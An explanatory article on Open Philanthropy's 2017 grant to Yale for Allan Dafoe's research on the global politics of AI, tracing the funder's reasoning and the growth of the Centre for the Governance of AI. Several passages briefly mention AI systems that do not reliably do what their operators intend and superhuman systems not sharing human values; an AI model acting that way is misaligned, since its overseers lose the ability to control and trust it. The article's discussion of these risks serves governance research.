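# Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Yale for Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI

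## What the grant paid for, and who received it

In July 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grantmaker, recommended two gifts totalling $299,320 to Yale University for research on the global politics of advanced artificial intelligence. Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science at Yale, was to lead the work and do part of it at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). His research group later grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which became an independent nonprofit in 2021 and advises governments, companies and other institutions on how to respond to AI.

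The Open Philanthropy Project later shortened its name to Open Philanthropy and, in November 2025, became Coefficient Giving. Its staff look for projects worth funding and recommend grants, which donors then pay for. The main donor in 2017 was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* lists the same grant, with an award date of July 2017. Nick Beckstead investigated the proposal for Open Philanthropy, which placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, where it hoped to build new fields of research.

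The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024, grew by a third in 2016, to around 24 people including associates and support staff, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. The *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* lists its four areas of research at the time of the grant: the long-run prospects of humanity, technical AI safety, biological risks and "AI strategy".

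### AI strategy and AI governance in 2017

FHI defined AI strategy as the study of how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. Dewey (2017), the programme officer who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, gave a more practical description in a talk that year. He said the field had to work out how governments, companies and other powerful actors should respond to each course AI might take. The dangers he described came from people's reactions to the technology. Governments or companies might race one another and spend less on safety to go faster, they might start a pre-emptive conflict, or the winner might use its advantage against the interests of most people. Dewey distinguished these "strategic risks" from misalignment, the problem of AI systems that do not reliably do what their operators intend.

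Both kinds of risk concerned what Open Philanthropy called transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution. The definition covers any kind of system with that impact, so it could include an AI that automated scientific research or one that did nearly everything a person can do.

The term "AI governance" was coming into use alongside "AI strategy". In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a machine learning workshop in December 2017, Dafoe defined the AI governance problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions to ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* later used a wider definition that included local as well as global norms and added laws, processes and politics.

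In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Dafoe used "AI strategy", "AI governance" and "AI politics" as names for the whole field, but he also used the last two for parts of it. His research agenda began with the "technical landscape", which covered trends in AI and properties such as how hard it is to make safe. "AI politics" covered how companies, governments and the public pursue their interests. "AI governance", in the narrow sense, covered the institutions these groups should build if they managed to cooperate. The projects in the December slides give a better idea of the daily work: case studies of nuclear power, cryptography and the space race, research on China's AI industry, models of how to slow an AI race, and ways of verifying international agreements.

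Few academics did any of this. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a February 2017 overview by FHI's Sebastian Farquhar, found only one large centre for AI strategy, at FHI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had worked on the subject for longer but was much smaller. Spending on AI safety as a whole doubled in 2016, from about $3.3 million to $6.6 million, while AI strategy budgets grew by about 20%. Farquhar counted only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. He noted that many people outside that community were moving into near-term AI policy, so the shortage was of people studying the long-term questions.

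Part of the difficulty was that the subject did not belong to any one university department. Dewey could find no natural academic home for people who combined knowledge of geopolitics, the history of technology policy and machine learning. In a talk in Boston, Dafoe (2017) recalled that when he presented the work at Yale, someone asked how he would be empirical about it. He said the doctoral students he met took the subject seriously, but political science did not entirely support research on the future. The abstract of Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme*, a separate $276,000 award with Dafoe at Yale as its primary investigator, also refers to "very little academic work" on the institutions that safe AI would need.

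### Dafoe and the Yale group

Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. Much of his early research was on the liberal peace, the observation that liberal countries rarely fight one another, and on whether democracy, capitalism or something else explains it. He also studied reputation and honour as motives for war, and wrote his 2012 Berkeley dissertation on the subject. *Honor and War* (2016), written with Devin Caughey, uses the records of Southern US presidents to examine how a leader's concern for reputation affects international disputes.

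The rest of the list is largely statistical. Political scientists can seldom run experiments on wars, so they infer causes from historical data. Dafoe worked on methods for doing this with fewer implausible assumptions. He also pressed colleagues to publish the files others need to check their results, and won a prize for open social science in 2015. At Yale he taught the final course in statistical methods for doctoral students in political science, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe*.

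Dafoe's Boston talk shows how he got from studying war to studying AI. His audience belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where effort does the most good, and he began with the statistics of battle deaths. Most wars are small, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths. The sizes of wars come close to following a power law, a distribution in which extreme cases are rare but not negligibly rare. If the pattern holds for wars larger than any so far, most of the expected harm comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more, so a researcher who wants to reduce the harm of war should not treat a small probability of a very large war as zero. The extrapolation is fragile, since nobody has data on wars of that size, and Dafoe told the audience not to take his numbers too seriously. He then applied the same reasoning to AI.

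Dafoe began working on AI before Open Philanthropy's gifts. In 2016 he was already a research associate of FHI. That year he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in *MIT Technology Review* defending concern about existential risk from AI. He also finished a working paper that year on policy for machine superintelligence, with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at FHI.

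Dafoe and Flynn also set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group in 2016. FHI described its mission as guiding researchers and political actors towards the best strategy as AI developed, and counted eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of the year. The group belonged to Yale, but one of its two founders worked for FHI, so it was connected to Oxford from the start. It was less established than these numbers suggest. Farquhar listed the Yale team among groups that were only "starting to form", mostly on low salaries or none.

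Ben Garfinkel, who now leads GovAI, was one of the founding members. He had studied physics, mathematics and philosophy as an undergraduate. In *Fireside Chat* (Anderljung and Garfinkel), he recalls that around 2016 almost nobody was thinking about the long-term governance of AI, and the first questions were very basic: what is going on, and what are we trying to do? He worked as a research assistant for about a year while holding a second job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, then moved to AI governance full-time.

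### The terms of the two gifts

Open Philanthropy set out the spending in a single sentence. The two gifts were to support:

- the hiring of two full-time research assistants;
- travel, conferences and other expenses of the research;
- salary, relocation and health insurance expenses connected with Dafoe's work in Oxford.

Two full-time posts were a considerable change for a group that ran mostly on volunteers. The last item is more unusual, because part of a grant to Yale went towards moving a Yale professor to Oxford. The grant therefore included the move from the beginning.

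FHI had probably planned for it. In its review of 2016, it announced that it was hiring "a leading international relations specialist" who came from a top American university and was keenly interested in AI. It didn't name the person, but the description fits Dafoe closely. In its update for the third quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that he had taken a year's sabbatical from Yale to work with its researchers, and that he and Flynn were organising its strategy team. Because he was on leave, he kept his post at Yale, which may be why the gifts went there and not to Oxford, but neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures gives a reason.

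Open Philanthropy attached no closing date to the gifts. Accounts of the grant usually treat it as support for about a year's work, which is a reasonable reading but rests on a single statement that Dafoe would do part of the research at FHI "over the next year". Open Philanthropy paid a follow-on grant directly to Oxford in 2018, and Beckstead was again the investigator.

The sum was modest by Open Philanthropy's standards. Two months earlier, it had recommended $1,536,222, about five times as much, for a fellowship, research and meetings on the same broad subject (Open Philanthropy, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*). FHI had received roughly £1.7 million from Open Philanthropy in the first quarter of the year (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). The Yale gifts come to about 3% of the $10.5 million that Farquhar forecast for all AI safety spending in 2017, a figure he called a very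 loose guess.

Both funders' descriptions give only the total, so the size of each gift is unknown. Neither explains why there were two gifts or names the research assistants. FHI's update for autumn 2017 mentions several junior people around its AI strategy work, including Garfinkel, the Yale doctoral student Baobao Zhang, the Oxford doctoral student Jade Leung and an intern, Tamay Besiroglu, but it does not connect any of them with the Yale money. Garfinkel did work as Dafoe's research assistant, but he places his start around 2016 and held another job at the same time, which fits poorly with a full-time post under a grant of July 2017.

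Open Philanthropy also did not publish any goals for the project. It named a subject, a leader and a list of costs, but did not specify papers to deliver, a number of people to train or a test of success. This is not unusual for a small grant to an academic, but anyone who judges the grant today has to choose the criteria.

### When the work began

Sources date GovAI's origin to 2016, 2017 or 2018, and one dates it to 2015. These dates are compatible because they refer to different groups.

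| Year | Group | Home |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre | FHI, Oxford |
| 2016 | Global Politics of AI Research Group | Yale |
| 2017 | Governance of AI Program | FHI, Oxford |
| 2018 | Centre for the Governance of AI | FHI, Oxford |
| 2021 | GovAI as an independent nonprofit | Oxford |

GovAI gives 2018 as its founding year and names the Yale group and the Oxford programme as its predecessors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also funded work in this area, traces the Oxford programme to the research centre that FHI opened in 2015. Both accounts are correct, since Bostrom, who led the older centre, and Dafoe, who led the Yale group, directed the programme together. The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) announced the programme's formation in an update on the last quarter of 2017. Open Philanthropy's gifts came after the Yale group had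 started, so they cannot have paid for its founding, but they came before the Oxford programme had a name and may have helped to establish it.

Dafoe was still at Yale when it received the grant in 2017. Open Philanthropy described him as an assistant professor there in July, FHI described him as on sabbatical from Yale that autumn, and his slides from December carry the names of both Yale and FHI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he is a visiting fellow, says he was a professor at Yale "before 2016", but that date cannot be right.

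The mistake probably comes from Dafoe's home page, which Longterm Wiki's *Allan Dafoe* reproduces. There he writes that "before 2016 (AlphaGo)" he worked as a professor at Yale on peace between great powers. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Dafoe has described it as part of how he came to work on AI. The year marks his turn to AI, which he made while still at Yale.

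## Why Open Philanthropy made the grant

Open Philanthropy justified the Yale grant on its grant page only by saying that the money "falls within our focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Its overview of that area, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is not much more specific. Open Philanthropy expressed interest there in technical research to prevent accidents, and in strategic and policy work to prepare society for major advances in AI.

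The reasons therefore have to come from what Open Philanthropy's staff wrote and said elsewhere. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky made the general case for spending money on AI risk in a blog post on 6 May 2016, fourteen months before the award. Dewey, the programme officer, gave his talk about a month after the award. Open Philanthropy explained its governance grants at length only in 2020, when it already knew how some of them had turned out. None of these statements discusses the Yale proposal, and Beckstead, who investigated it, made none of them. They explain why Open Philanthropy wanted work of this kind, but not why it chose Dafoe or settled on $299,320.

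### Karnofsky's case in 2016

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky judged AI by the criteria Open Philanthropy applied to every cause: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether there is useful work to fund).

On importance, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was moderately confident in that figure and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He expected the effects of AI to be mostly good, but he worried that someone might misuse a very powerful technology, or that a system might pursue the wrong goal, especially if institutions raced to deploy it and took too few precautions. He thought the possible harm was so large that even a 10% chance made AI more important than any US policy issue the funder had worked on.

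Work on risks from advanced AI received little funding. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, published *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), which put the annual budgets of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on technical safety, at about $1 million each. In the same investigation, Open Philanthropy listed research in law, ethics, economics and policy among the things a donor could fund. Karnofsky specifically wanted institutions with policy expertise to think through different scenarios for transformative AI and work out how governments, companies and researchers should react in each. He also wanted them to work with AI researchers to find early signs that a particular scenario was becoming more likely. Dafoe later described a similar research agenda.

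Karnofsky's biggest reservation had long been tractability, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on something so distant and poorly understood could easily be futile. He answered that philanthropy is good at slow, steady support for growing fields, which means choosing groups "based largely on their leadership and mission, rather than immediate plans for impact". The Yale grant closely follows this advice, because it specified a leader and a subject but no results. Karnofsky also argued that if the early research proved useless, the researchers would still be available when needed.

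However, he was less sure about strategy research than about technical work. He could list open technical problems, but said only that he "preliminarily" felt there was useful strategic work to do. The people he most wanted to attract had technical backgrounds, while Dafoe was a political scientist.

Karnofsky also thought that funding strategy and policy work could backfire. People whose job was to think about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which might bring regulation too early. In 2016 he believed that regulation would probably do more harm than good, because it could delay useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. He was still willing to fund the work, because AI risk had by then received so much publicity that premature regulation was a danger anyway. Credible analysts could advise governments on whether and when to step in, even if their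 advice was to do nothing for the foreseeable future. A university professor studying the politics of AI is better suited to giving such advice than a campaign would be.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had hardly begun to fund the policy research that Karnofsky wanted, apart from whatever FHI spent on strategy. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported about $11 million in AI grants for 2016. About half went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and most of the rest went to a machine learning institute in Montreal and to FHI. He described the year's grants as a mixture of technical safety research in universities and support for existing organisations.

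### Dewey's talk in August 2017

*EAs in entrepreneurship* (EA Global, 2017), a page that lists talks from an effective altruism conference, dates Dewey's talk to 11 August 2017. That date is probably approximate, because more than a dozen talks have the same date and time, to the minute. Karnofsky noted in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that grants had often taken months to get from recommendation to announcement, so Open Philanthropy may have decided on the Yale grant well before July. Dewey was therefore describing an approach that the funder was already following.

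Dewey (2017) started from the strategic risks of AI races and misuse. If humanity came to exert most of its influence over the world through AI, governments and companies would have strong reasons to compete for control of it.

Dewey thought transformative AI was much more likely to go well if professionals had already worked on the problem for years and criticised one another's ideas than if it came as a surprise, when few people had spent much of their careers thinking about it. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to build the fields in which those professionals would work.

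An audience member asked how this would prevent an arms race. Dewey replied tentatively that nobody should have to invent a strategy in a panic at the last minute, and that experts who had prepared could give rival groups detailed plans for coordinating. He did not know what the plans would contain, and he gave that as a reason to train the experts.

Field-building also gave the funder something to measure. Donors who want to affect the long-run course of civilisation get very little feedback, because nobody can compare how the future would turn out under different interventions, but they can track the size and quality of a field from year to year. Dewey admitted that growth might turn out to be the wrong aim. He did not discuss the risk that a field can grow while giving bad advice.

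Dewey knew where to find people for technical safety research. Machine learning departments already had researchers with the right skills, and a funder could pay for professors, students and workshops. AI strategy had no comparable departments, and Dewey said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". It was funding FHI and talking to government groups, think tanks and companies. It was also making "a few experimental grants to people in academia and elsewhere" to see who would be productive.

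Dewey did not name the recipients, but the Yale gifts fit his description. Dafoe was an academic with a new and mostly unpaid group, and the money paid for a small staff and some time in Oxford. If this was one of the experiments, Open Philanthropy was testing Dafoe's ability to do the research and attract others to it more than it was testing a theory.

Dewey's answer to another question in the talk, about whether AI developers should be open about their research, shows why he wanted specialists. He said that openness looks attractive to someone who fears that a small group will take too much power, because it spreads the technology widely, but dangerous to someone who fears that a single hostile actor could do immense damage. He did not think a simple argument could settle the matter, and wanted people to work through the details of each scenario.

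### Sign uncertainty and hits-based giving

In a 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser on its AI governance grants, Open Philanthropy described the problem of "sign uncertainty", in which a funder does not know whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development could improve politics by raising economic growth, or it could leave too little time to make the systems safe.

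The problem matters a great deal to a funder that practises hits-based giving, accepting that most of its grants may achieve little because a few may achieve a great deal. As an example of a hit, Muehlhauser cites a task force on nuclear proliferation that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report for it on the Soviet arsenal and presented their findings to the US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a law to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

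Muehlhauser used the story only to show how much technology governance can achieve, and said that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as important in AI. He adds in his footnotes that, according to Carter, the senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. It is therefore hard to say how much the foundations' money changed, even in the funder's model case.

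A worked example in the same post shows why harm is a bigger problem for this kind of funder than failure. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that the chance of success is still 40%, but there is also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which leaves a 40% chance of no effect. The expected benefit becomes

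(0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000.

Both grants have a 60% chance of doing no good, and the riskier one is still twice as likely to help as to harm. But the riskier grant costs twice as much per unit of expected benefit. If its chance of harm rose to 30%, it would cost $100,000 per unit, and at 40% its expected benefit would be zero. Open Philanthropy wanted its grants to meet a minimum expected benefit per dollar, so sign uncertainty could rule out a goal that would probably have done some good.

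The same calculation shows why a funder in this position might pay for research before advocacy. If a researcher could identify the harmful 20% of cases in advance, the funder could avoid them, and the expected benefit would go back up from 20 units to 40. The research would be worth those 20 extra units, minus its cost. Real research on politics is much less reliable, but it can have some value even if it only makes the worst mistakes less likely. Advocacy for one goal doesn't provide this benefit, because an advocate has already decided that the goal is good.

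Open Philanthropy therefore gave priority to research on which goals would help, and named its grants to GovAI as an example. It also named GovAI under field-building, which meant finding and supporting capable people. The two purposes fit together because a funder that does not yet know what to advocate can still train people who may be able to work it out. Open Philanthropy also funded some advocacy for goals it had come to think were good. For instance, it supported work on ways to be highly confident that advanced AI systems are safe, and on making more people aware of how hard this is.

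Even research carries some risk of doing more harm than good. In 2016 Karnofsky feared that people paid to study misuse of AI would draw attention to it and so bring on bad regulation. Muehlhauser acknowledged that some doubt usually remained about whether even work he admired would do more good than harm. A university group with no fixed policy to promote carries less of this risk than a lobbying organisation, but its members may later give governments wrong advice.

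Berger and Oehlsen gave a similar account in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025). They wrote that uncertainty had led Open Philanthropy to support academic research, new institutions and training, and to give grantees a lot of freedom. It also supported people who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies, which Berger and Oehlsen considered a strength. This account fits the loose terms of the Yale grant, although they were defending their own organisation's choices many years later.

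Some of this reasoning existed when Open Philanthropy made the grant. Karnofsky's fear of a backlash and Dewey's uncertainty about openness are both cases of sign uncertainty, though neither used the term. The calculation and the double description of GovAI come from 2020, when GovAI was already an established centre in Oxford. Open Philanthropy had much less information in 2017.

### The other early grants

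The Yale gifts made up less than 1% of Open Philanthropy's 2017 spending on AI, which Karnofsky put at about $40 million. Of that, $30 million went to OpenAI and $6.5 million to three technical safety projects. Karnofsky did not mention any governance grant in his review of the year.

In the 2020 post, Muehlhauser listed every grant that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for AI governance and roughly estimated how much of each went to that purpose. By his estimate, only four grants from before 2018 were more than 90% for governance. They went to Yale, the UCLA School of Law, the economist Robin Hanson at George Mason University, and Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AI Impacts, a small research group, is also a useful comparison, although he put its share for governance at 35% to 90%.

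| Recipient | First grant | Later grants for the same work, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| George Mason University (Hanson) | 2016 | None listed |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 2018 |
| UCLA School of Law (Parson and Re) | 2017 | None listed |
| CNAS (Danzig) | 2017 | 2018 |
| Yale University (Dafoe) | 2017 | 2018 and 2020, at Oxford |

A law school, an economist, a former official, a small research group and a political scientist have little in common, as one would expect if the funder did not know where the field would come from. The grant amounts varied just as much. AI Impacts received only $32,000 for its work on strategic questions, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* (2017), and later $100,000 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki.

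UCLA received by far the most of the three recipients whose grant amounts are given here. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law*, the law professors Edward Parson and Richard Re wanted to hire two research fellows for three years each. They planned to produce academic papers and organise workshops and other meetings on AI governance. Helen Toner investigated the proposal.

The fivefold gap between the UCLA and Yale totals is a little misleading because UCLA's $1,536,222 was spread over three years, or about $512,000 a year. If the Yale money was for a single year, as people usually assume, UCLA had about 1.7 times as much to spend annually. Each project planned to hire two full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy was making similar bets on law and political science, but it committed to the law project for longer.

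Open Philanthropy described UCLA's plans at the start of the project, so its grant page cannot show how they turned out. The lack of a later grant on the 2020 list is not evidence that the plans failed. Three-year fellowships funded by a May 2017 gift would have lasted until at least mid-2020, and a project can also end because it has met its goals. Open Philanthropy also said that its governance spending varied greatly from year to year, depending on staff time and the opportunities it happened to find.

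Open Philanthropy's later grants to Dafoe do not prove that his project had done better than the others it funded early on. It did not publish a common test for the early grants, which differed in size and length. It completed an internal review of its AI grants during 2017, but Karnofsky wrote only that a public summary might follow. He had also warned that most grants would need several years to have a noticeable effect, if they had one at all. Dafoe's research had had little time to influence anything by 2018, so when Open Philanthropy funded him again that year, it was probably relying on its opinion of him and his early work.

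## From Yale to Oxford to independence, 2017 to 2021

Dafoe's move to Oxford took several months to become permanent. FHI started its Governance of AI Program in 2017 while he was on sabbatical from Yale. In the notice for his January 2018 talk at Stanford, he is still an assistant professor at Yale "beginning research" on the international politics of transformative AI. By May, when Wiblin and Harris published their interview with him, he was a senior research fellow at Oxford and director of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

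The centre was the Oxford programme under a new name. GovAI said in its annual report for 2018 that it had changed the name to signal its growth and its plans for more. It had five full-time researchers and two new project managers, who together filled one and a half posts. In the interview, Dafoe counted almost a dozen people, but he probably included affiliates and part-time staff.

After the move, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £323,646 in 2018, worth $429,770 at the time. The subject, leader and grant investigator were the same as before, and Open Philanthropy referred back to the funds it had recommended in 2017, "while Professor Dafoe was at Yale". This is the best evidence that it regarded the Yale and Oxford work as a single project. The new gift was about 44% larger than the two Yale gifts together, but Open Philanthropy did not list the costs it would cover or say how long it should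 last, so it is unclear whether Dafoe's annual budget grew by as much.

### Dafoe's research agenda

The main product of Dafoe's first year in Oxford was *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a 53-page guide to the new field. The first draft is dated July 2017, the month of the Yale award, and version 1.0 is dated August 2018. Dafoe therefore probably began it before any of the money arrived, but he revised it during the year the grant is usually taken to cover. He names no funder in his acknowledgements, but he thanks Karnofsky and Muehlhauser among the people who helped most, and Dewey for suggesting a clear statement of the risks. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore contributed ideas to the guide, whether or not their employer paid for it.

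Dafoe kept the definition of the AI governance problem from his December 2017 slides and explained how the field differs from AI safety. Safety researchers study how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it, and try to make sure those people have the incentives, time, training and resources to do it well.

He illustrated the problem with a scenario set a year in the future. A leading laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could build systems within 6 to 24 months that outperform humans in areas such as persuasion, hacking, military strategy or AI research. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to make them safe. Dafoe wanted researchers to have useful advice ready for the laboratory and for governments before either needed it.

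He identified four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- A great power could start a war to prevent a rival from gaining an advantage, or AI could speed up a crisis until leaders lost control of it.
- Developers could build superhuman systems that do not share human values.
- Constant competition could force everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up.

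Dafoe described all four as negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. A company that neglects safety to finish early gets the profit but bears only a small part of the risk. Markets deal badly with such harms, and these would also cross borders and generations, which is why he emphasized institutions so heavily.

The agenda keeps Dafoe's three-part division of the field, but renames the last part "AI ideal governance". He compared the three parts to tasks in planning a city: knowing the price and strength of steel, understanding what developers and residents want and where they will clash, and drawing up a plan they could all accept.

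On the technical side, Dafoe put one question ahead of the rest: will AI improve suddenly across many tasks at once? If so, there is little point in studying the order in which particular abilities will arrive. He explained one way this could happen with a simple model in which progress depends on the scarcest of three inputs:

progress = min(X, Y, Z).

If Y and Z are already at 1 but X is at 0, progress is 0, and raising X to 1 immediately raises progress to 1. The inputs might be algorithms, data and computing power. A large stock of computers could be of little use for years until somebody found the right algorithm, and then AI would improve very quickly. Dafoe called this unused reserve an "overhang". He also gave the case against a sudden jump, which is that technological progress has usually been gradual, uneven and spread over many places.

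Another technical question with political consequences is how many resources it takes to make AI safe. At the pessimistic end of Dafoe's range, making a superintelligent system safe would take more resources than developing it, like landing on the moon without a test launch. The more resources safety takes, the more tempted competitors are to skip it. The answer also affects which rules would help, for example whether AI scientists need a formal role in decisions or whistleblowers need legal protection.

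Dafoe thought international security was potentially the most important subject in AI politics, and he gave particular attention to races. The crucial question is whether a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. Dafoe called this plausible and important but did not treat it as settled, and he cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when competitors are far apart. If a smaller margin does make a race more dangerous, a leader with a long lead can be careful, and it might be better for leading developers to keep their methods to themselves, even though AI researchers traditionally publish their work.

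He also worried that talk of a race could start one. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he discussed Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin had made it off the cuff while talking to Russian students about their science projects, but newspapers and security experts treated it as a sign of Russian policy. A country that believes another considers AI strategic has to prepare for what the other might do, even if it does not consider AI strategic itself.

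Countries would need to cooperate to avoid or end a race, and Dafoe listed six conditions that make cooperation more likely. The parties should see a strong common interest and trust one another. They should agree on what compliance means and be able to check it easily. They should also have little to lose if the other side cheats and little to gain from cheating themselves. He thought AI did poorly on the last four but might do well on the first two, partly because relations between China and the West were cooperative by the standards of past arms races. This was optimistic even in 2018, since he discussed the Trump administration's trade war with China elsewhere in the agenda.

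Dafoe described four kinds of international body that could help, in order of increasing power:

- an agency that sets safety standards, which he considered feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing;
- a body that also checks compliance and authorises countries to impose sanctions, on the model of the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- a body strong enough to enforce the rules itself;
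- a body that controls the dangerous technology directly, as the United States proposed for nuclear materials after the Second World War.

The stronger versions raise the hardest problem in ideal governance. A body that could find and shut down every dangerous AI project might need extensive surveillance and highly concentrated power, and whoever captured it could create totalitarianism, the first risk on Dafoe's list. He described this as a tension between security and autonomy, and asked which arrangements would provide enough security while infringing least on freedom. He did not have an answer, and admitted that ideal governance was the least developed part of both the agenda and the field.

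The agenda contains far more questions than any group could have studied, and Dafoe deliberately did not rank them. He advised readers to choose whatever interested them most and "start furiously working". The agenda is therefore a poor standard for judging what his group achieved, but it suited Open Philanthropy's aim of building a field. Dafoe was less open-minded in his choice of subjects, concentrating on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized them.

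### Other early publications

One gap Dafoe wanted to fill was knowledge of China. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) used his own translations of Chinese policy documents to correct several common beliefs. For example, he showed that local governments and companies had made their own AI plans before the national plan of July 2017, and that ministries, companies and laboratories were pursuing separate interests. Many foreign observers had thought that China's AI policy came from the top and began with the national plan.

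Ding also tried to measure China's progress in AI. He identified four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and a commercial AI industry. He found measurable proxies for each, calculated each country's share of the world total, and combined the shares into an index from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and Ding calculated that data would have to matter more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States. He called the index, which describes the situation in early 2018, a first estimate, limited because few measures were reliable for both countries.

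Ding published the report in March 2018 under the centre's new name. The Yale grant may have funded it, since the timing fits, but Ding names no funder and thanks only individuals, including Dafoe and Muehlhauser. The Future of Life Institute also paid Dafoe's programme to study Chinese AI research and policy, so the report's subject does not show who funded it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the group's most widely reported early publication, had a weaker connection with the grant. It examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm within about five years. The 26 authors included Dafoe, Garfinkel, Flynn and Helen Toner, who was then at Open Philanthropy. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace.

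They applied this to three areas. In digital security, a fraudster has to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and carefully researching a single victim, but AI could write a convincing personal message to each of those millions. In physical security, they worried about drones, including swarms too large for people to steer. In political security, they feared mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos, above all in authoritarian states.

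Brundage and colleagues recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers take possible misuse into account when they choose and publish their work, that the field learn from computer security, and that more kinds of experts join the discussion. They also proposed studying whether researchers should assess the risks of some work before publishing it, or share it only with selected people. This proposal challenged the openness of AI research. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

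GovAI later counted the report among its work and described it as "incubated and largely prepared" by GovAI and FHI. But the report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, five months before the Yale award. The gifts may have paid for some of Dafoe's time on the final text, but the project would have existed without them. The report also excludes competition between developers who neglect safety, which was central to Dafoe's agenda.

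A survey of American opinion followed the agenda more closely. Dafoe had argued that the public can push a reluctant government into a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that the satellite did not matter much, yet within months the public reaction had changed US technology policy. He wanted to know, before a comparable shock, how people might react to AI.

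*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling company YouGov in June 2018. Zhang and Dafoe had registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. More people supported developing AI than opposed it, although the share in favour was 41%, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site. Support was higher among men and among people with more money, education or experience of technology. An overwhelming majority thought that AI and robots needed careful management, but in a later report for the Brookings Institution, Zhang found no public consensus on how to regulate facial recognition, social media algorithms or autonomous weapons.

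The survey took place almost a year after the Yale award, so the grant could have contributed to it. But the only funder GovAI links to the surveys in its summary is the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, whose grant was to support more surveys in Europe, China and elsewhere.

GovAI's publication lists are a poor guide to what the grant funded, because they can include work done before it. GovAI listed *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace, Dafoe, Zhang and others, among its work for 2018 because a journal published it that year. But the researchers answered the questions in 2016, and the authors released the paper in May 2017, two months before the award.

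### The other funders

Dafoe's group had several sources of money by the end of 2018. Besides the $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, GovAI reported working with Zhang on a $250,000 grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. It also thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, without giving an amount. Open Philanthropy had awarded by far the largest sum, £13.3 million, to FHI as a whole. In 2020, GovAI added the European Research Council to its list of supporters.

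| Funder | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 | $299,320 | Dafoe's research, through Yale |
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | £323,646 ($429,770) | Dafoe's research, through Oxford |
| Future of Life Institute | $276,000 | Governance of AI Programme |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $250,000 | Joint work with Zhang |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | FHI as a whole |
| Leverhulme Trust | Not stated | Not stated |
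| European Research Council | Not stated | Not stated |

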